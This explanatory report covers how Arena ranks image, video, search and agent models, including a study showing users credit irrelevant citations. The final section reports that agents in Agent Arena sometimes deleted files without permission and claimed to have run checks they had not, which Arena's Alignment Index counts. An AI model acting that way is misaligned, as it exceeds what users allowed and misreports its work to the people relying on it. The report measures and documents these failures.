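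Users can compare two images in seconds, whereas reading two long answers can take minutes, but a quick look can miss a lot. One of Arena's example prompts asks for a Spanish quotation in black handwritten lettering, flowers in the top left corner, a character in a striped shirt on a wooden crate, a potted plant and a red heart. One image might have lovely colors but a misspelled word, while the other spells everything correctly but leaves out the crate. The user has to weigh beauty against accuracy, and Arena records only the final choice.

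Resolution can also affect a model's score. In October 2025, LMArena listed two versions of ByteDance's Seedream 4 that ran on the same outside platform. The high-resolution version scored 16 points higher than the standard one in text-to-image and 46 points higher in image editing. With a 46-point lead, it should win about 57% of the image-editing battles between them that don't end in a tie.

Arena offers style-controlled rankings only for text, vision, search and documents, not for generated images. A style correction for images would be hard to define because color and lighting are often part of what the user asked for.

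### Subject categories and the prompt filter

Until February 2026, Text-to-Image Arena had separate categories for prompts that users wrote and prompts that came ready-made. That division was little help to someone looking for a model to design a logo. On 9 February, after analyzing more than 4 million prompts, Arena replaced it with seven subjects:

- photorealistic and cinematic images (about 43% of prompts)
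- product, branding and commercial design
- cartoon, anime and fantasy
- art
- portraits
- text rendering
- 3D imaging and modeling (about 10%)

A prompt can belong to several categories or none, and some categories are broad. Arena's example for 3D modeling is a Pixar-style picture of a woman eating in her kitchen, which tests visual style more than the construction of a 3D object. The text category contains prompts that ask for lettering, but users still vote on the whole picture.

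Some models' relative performance varied by category. On 28 January 2026, GPT-Image-1.5 ranked first overall, while Google's Nano Banana Pro did better in 3D. Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall and 6th in portraits. Flux 2 Dev was strong in commercial design, art and text but weak in portraits.

At the same time, Arena started using a language model to filter out unsuitable prompts, which removed about 15% of all prompts. Arena's examples of unsuitable prompts include a request for a text-only résumé, a video scene with camera movements, a joke about cryptocurrency and the words "Random sfw". Other users had asked for edits without uploading an image.

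After the filter, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. Arena says votes on the removed prompts had blurred real differences between models. Suppose a model wins 64% of normal battles, a lead of 100 points, but 15% of all its battles are decided at random. Its overall win rate is then 0.85 × 64% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 62%, and its lead shrinks to about 84 points. Removing the random battles restores the full 100 points without changing the models' order.

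Arena says the new rankings are more stable and reliable. The wider gaps fit that claim but don't prove it, because a filter that wrongly removed prompts on which weaker models do well would also widen them. Arena's post gives no error rate for the filter, unlike its reports on the chat classifiers.

### The latest image rankings

Before the change, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) counted 3,846,390 votes on 37 models on 16 December 2025. By 29 November 2026, the art category alone had 953,510 votes on 88 models, according to Arena (2026). These were its leaders:

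| Model | Art score |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 1,422 |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, medium (OpenAI) | 1,418 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare (OpenAI) | 1,391 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 (Microsoft) | 1,376 |

The first two are practically tied. Nano Banana Pro, which led in 3D in January, was 23rd in art. Arena also notes that the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, has 86% of the leader's score, but this percentage is misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The gap is about 200 points, so the open model should win only about 24% of decided battles against the leader.

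Companies now advertise their category results. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the model scored 79 points higher than the previous version overall and 91 points higher in text rendering. In the November art ranking, the new version led by 57 points. The dates differ, but its advantage seems to be smaller in art than in text rendering.

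### Editing and video

In the image-editing arena, users upload a picture and ask for a change, so a good result has to make that change and leave the rest of the picture as it was. Since January 2026 Arena has ranked edits of one image separately from edits that combine several. In July it added the seven subject categories to both rankings.

The video rankings opened in August 2025 on the chat platform Discord, where other users could vote on a pair of videos along with the person who had written the prompt. The models' names appeared after two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before that. Other users could judge whether a video looked good but might not know what the prompt writer had in mind, so Arena also published a ranking based only on prompt writers' votes. Arena began moving video to its website in January 2026 and expected scores to shift as a broader public brought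 new kinds of prompts and more languages. Since March, only prompt writers have been able to vote, and Arena has dropped the separate ranking.

Sound makes a large difference in these votes. In October 2025, Google's Veo 3 scored 1,356 points in text-to-video with sound, 100 more than without it.

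## RepoChat, Search Arena and Agent Arena

To answer some questions, a model must first find material, such as the right file in a large software project or this morning's news. Arena has built three arenas for this kind of work. In the newest, Agent Arena, users no longer choose between two outputs.

### Questions about a code repository

In February 2025 Arena described RepoChat, an arena for questions about repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A user supplied a link to a repository and a question, such as how the project worked or how to fix a reported bug. The system looked for the relevant files and passed them to the answering model with the question, so the user didn't have to paste in any code. SE Arena, a separate academic project, also has a feature called RepoChat.

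A vote on such an answer therefore also depends on how well the file search worked. If the bug is in the login code and the search returns only the installation guide, even a strong model will have to answer without seeing the relevant code.

RepoChat was not among the rankings in Arena's menu in November 2026. Users can now connect a GitHub repository in Agent Mode. According to Arena (2026), the model edits a copy of the code and submits its changes for the user to review.

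### What people ask a model that can search

Search Arena opened on 18 March 2025 as a separate tab on Arena's website. Users knew that the models there could search the web. The paper *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, analyzed the first seven weeks, up to 8 May. The dataset contains 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

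The data cover 13 models, nearly all search-augmented models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Each company formats citations differently, which could reveal which model wrote an answer, so the site randomly showed answers in either the company's format or a common one. The format made little difference to the ranking. Arena tested no unreleased models in Search Arena during this period and gave companies no early access to the data, so the criticism of private testing in *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't apply to these votes.

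Only 19.3% of the prompts were simple fact lookups, such as who invented something or when. In the rest, people wanted recommendations, analysis, explanations, summaries, instructions or a piece of writing. Lookups averaged 17 words, compared with 67 for other prompts. GPT-4.1 classified the prompts, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 150.

Standard tests of search models consist mostly of fact lookups. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. On a sample of 500, ten search models all scored between 89% and 93%, too close to rank with any confidence. The same models' average win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. This wider spread makes the models much easier to rank, but it is less clear what the higher-ranked ones do better.

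### How citations enter the Bradley-Terry model

To investigate this, Miroyan and colleagues used Arena's method for style control. They added a term βz to the log-odds of a win, where z is the normalized difference between the two answers' citation counts. A positive β means that answers with more citations win more often than expected from the models' strengths.

The estimate for β was 0.209. When two models are equally strong, a z of 1 multiplies the odds of the answer with more citations by e^0.209, or 1.23, so it should win about 55% of decided battles. A separate term for length had a coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to 58%. Both percentages are for one unit on the normalized scale, not for one more link or word.

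Both effects varied with the type of request. Length mattered less than half as much for fact lookups as overall. The number of citations mattered most for analysis and had no clear effect on requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging, probably because people can test a bug fix but have little besides the sources to judge a market analysis by.

The type of source made a smaller difference. Citing programming sites, blogs, forums and social media was associated with slightly more wins, and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer. In one battle about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winning one cited a news outlet's more up-to-date sports pages. Miroyan and colleagues also suspect that many Wikipedia articles are too long and general to help with a specific question.

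Correcting for length, number of citations and type of source together moved the models' scores closer to one another, especially those of Perplexity's top three models. As in chat, the correction can also remove differences that reflect real quality. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its battles on average when it retrieved more web content and 57.6% at the medium setting. Reading more pages gives a model more to cite and may also improve its answers.

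The early data were unsettled. In its launch post, based on the first 7,000 votes, Arena had found no clear difference between the same two versions and suggested that more web content might make answers worse.

### Whether the links support the claims

A high number of citations could be a good sign if the cited pages back up the answer. Miroyan and colleagues tested this in five steps:

1. They drew about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, or roughly 800 in total. The appendix puts the final number at 780.
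2. They downloaded the cited web pages, more than 20,000 documents, and dropped conversations whose pages they couldn't retrieve.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into individual claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it.
4. The same model labeled each pair. The page could support the claim, be irrelevant to it or contradict it.
5. The researchers counted the three kinds of pairs in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

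Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. By the same calculation as before, both correspond to winning about 57% of decided battles between equally strong models. Users thus seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The irrelevant links were often hard to spot because the source was on a related topic or the answer went slightly beyond what the page contained. For example, an answer might give a phone's battery life as 20 hours and link to a review that praises the battery without giving a figure. A reader would have to open the review to notice.

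Miroyan and colleagues warn that their analysis is correlational. People may have voted for another quality that tends to come with citations, such as thoroughness, because an answer with more claims can hold more links of every kind. Length alone probably doesn't explain the overall preference for citations, since the number of citations in the launch data still mattered after Arena corrected for length and type of source. But that check didn't separate good links from bad ones.

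Errors in the labels could also make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. If Gemini marked some supporting pages as irrelevant, the coefficient for irrelevant citations would include some of users' preference for supporting ones. Experts checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate. A cleaner test would show different users the same answer with different links. The researchers leave such controlled experiments to future work.

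To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 samples. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, so the margin of error is at least 9 points. Some disagreement is natural, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted. But the experts and users could still agree 68% of the time if many users never opened a link.

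King, Miroyan and Wu gave a more favorable account in a summary for Arena's users. They wrote that "trust is earned through transparency" and that citations help people evaluate what they read. They didn't mention the irrelevant citations, which are the best reason to doubt that people used the links this way.

### Swapping models between the two arenas

To see what search itself contributes, Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with search in ordinary chat and without search in Search Arena.

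| Where the battles took place | Search model won | Model without search won | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 143 | 156 | 245 |
| Search Arena | 126 | 90 | 99 |

Users compared the two versions in ordinary chat, and the site hid the citations so they wouldn't sway the vote. The difference of 13 wins could easily be due to chance. The search version did better on fact lookups, while the version without search did slightly better on tasks such as rewriting and translation, where it more often used lists and headings.

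In Search Arena, the version without search did clearly worse, and a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. But it faced all the other search models, not its own search version, so the 126 losses don't isolate the effect of search. As a rough comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 42% of its decided battles without search, while its average win rate in Search Arena with search was about 67%. The mix of opponents differed, but a 25-point gap is too large for that alone to explain.

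Citations may explain part of the gap. The site hid them in ordinary chat but showed them in Search Arena. Users there favored answers with more links, and a model without search had no retrieved pages to cite. Some users may have preferred a search model's answer because it looked better sourced, even when the content was no better.

Search raised the Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA to about 90% but lowered their scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts where another model judges the answers.

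### The search leaderboard since August 2025

Arena opened a public search leaderboard on 6 August 2025. On 26 August it removed the style correction, describing this as the default setting while it studied the effects of style in search. The default score therefore includes any advantage a model gets from long answers and many links.

In July 2026 Arena added an optional adjustment for factual accuracy to its text and search rankings. Arena takes a random sample of battles, extracts the claims that someone could check on the web, and has AI search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. The adjusted ranking weights these results at 25% and users'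 votes at 75%.

Arena checked more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 Search Arena battles and rated 89% of them true. Answers averaged nearly ten claims, about one of them false. Models that users liked better were only slightly more accurate. As accuracy received more weight in the scores, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held steady or gained points, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or lost points.

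This adjustment addresses part of the problem that Miroyan and colleagues found. It penalizes false claims but not true claims with irrelevant links. Because it uses averages, it also favors answers that surround an error with safe statements. One false claim among ten lowers the score less than one among five, although both answers mislead the reader once.

The models and probably the prompts have changed since the 2025 study. A classifier now sends Search Arena the prompts that seem to need the web, so users no longer have to choose search themselves. On 13 October 2026, Arena added eight models to the search ranking, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8 Max. The spring 2025 ranking, which had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro practically tied for first, is now only of historical interest.

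### Agent Arena: ranking without battles

Comparing two outputs becomes impractical when a task takes an hour and dozens of messages. In Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, each user works with a single agent that can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena picks the agent's main model at random and never reveals its name. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the most common kind, at 17.5%, followed by research and lookup at 10.8%.

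Because the choice of model is random, differences in results between large groups of sessions should come from the models rather than from the users or their tasks. Arena calculates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average one and calls the difference net improvement. The overall score is the average over several signals. There were five at launch, and by 18 November 2026 Arena listed four:

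- **Task completion:** whether the user confirms that the task is done
- **Praise vs complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- **Steerability:** how well the model follows the user's directions and corrections
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely its commands fail through its own mistakes

Arena changed two of these definitions in the autumn of 2026 because the old ones rewarded the wrong behavior. Until 30 September, the steerability score counted only the turns after a user's correction. A model that made two mistakes in 20 turns and fixed one when told would have scored 50%, while a model that made ten and fixed seven would have scored 70%, even though the first made far fewer mistakes. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge.

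The command-line signal had a similar flaw because it measured how quickly a model recovered after an error, so a model that made no errors earned no credit. Since 12 October it has measured failures per command, and a language model now classifies which failures are the agent's fault. This changed many models' scores even though the models behaved the same. Scores can also change when a strong new model raises the average. The net improvement of 12.19% that Arena (2026) listed for Claude Opus 5 on 13 August is therefore not comparable with later figures.

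Arena now also publishes indexes for particular kinds of agent work. Its *Coding Index* (2026) is based on about 1.06 million sessions up to 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These points don't come from battles, so the lead can't be converted into a win rate. Fable was second to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in task completion, so its lead came from the other signals. Its median cost per task was $33.11, compared with $8.60 for Opus.

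A user's approval is weak evidence when the agent misreports its own work. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which counts three kinds of failure in agent sessions:

- **Unauthorized action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed
- **False attribution:** it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts
- **Deceptive completion:** it claims to have finished a task when it hasn't

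The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and found that newer generations did better. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not. A user who believes such a claim may confirm that the task is done, which would raise the model's task-completion score. If Arena detects the false claim, the same session should count against the model in the Alignment Index.
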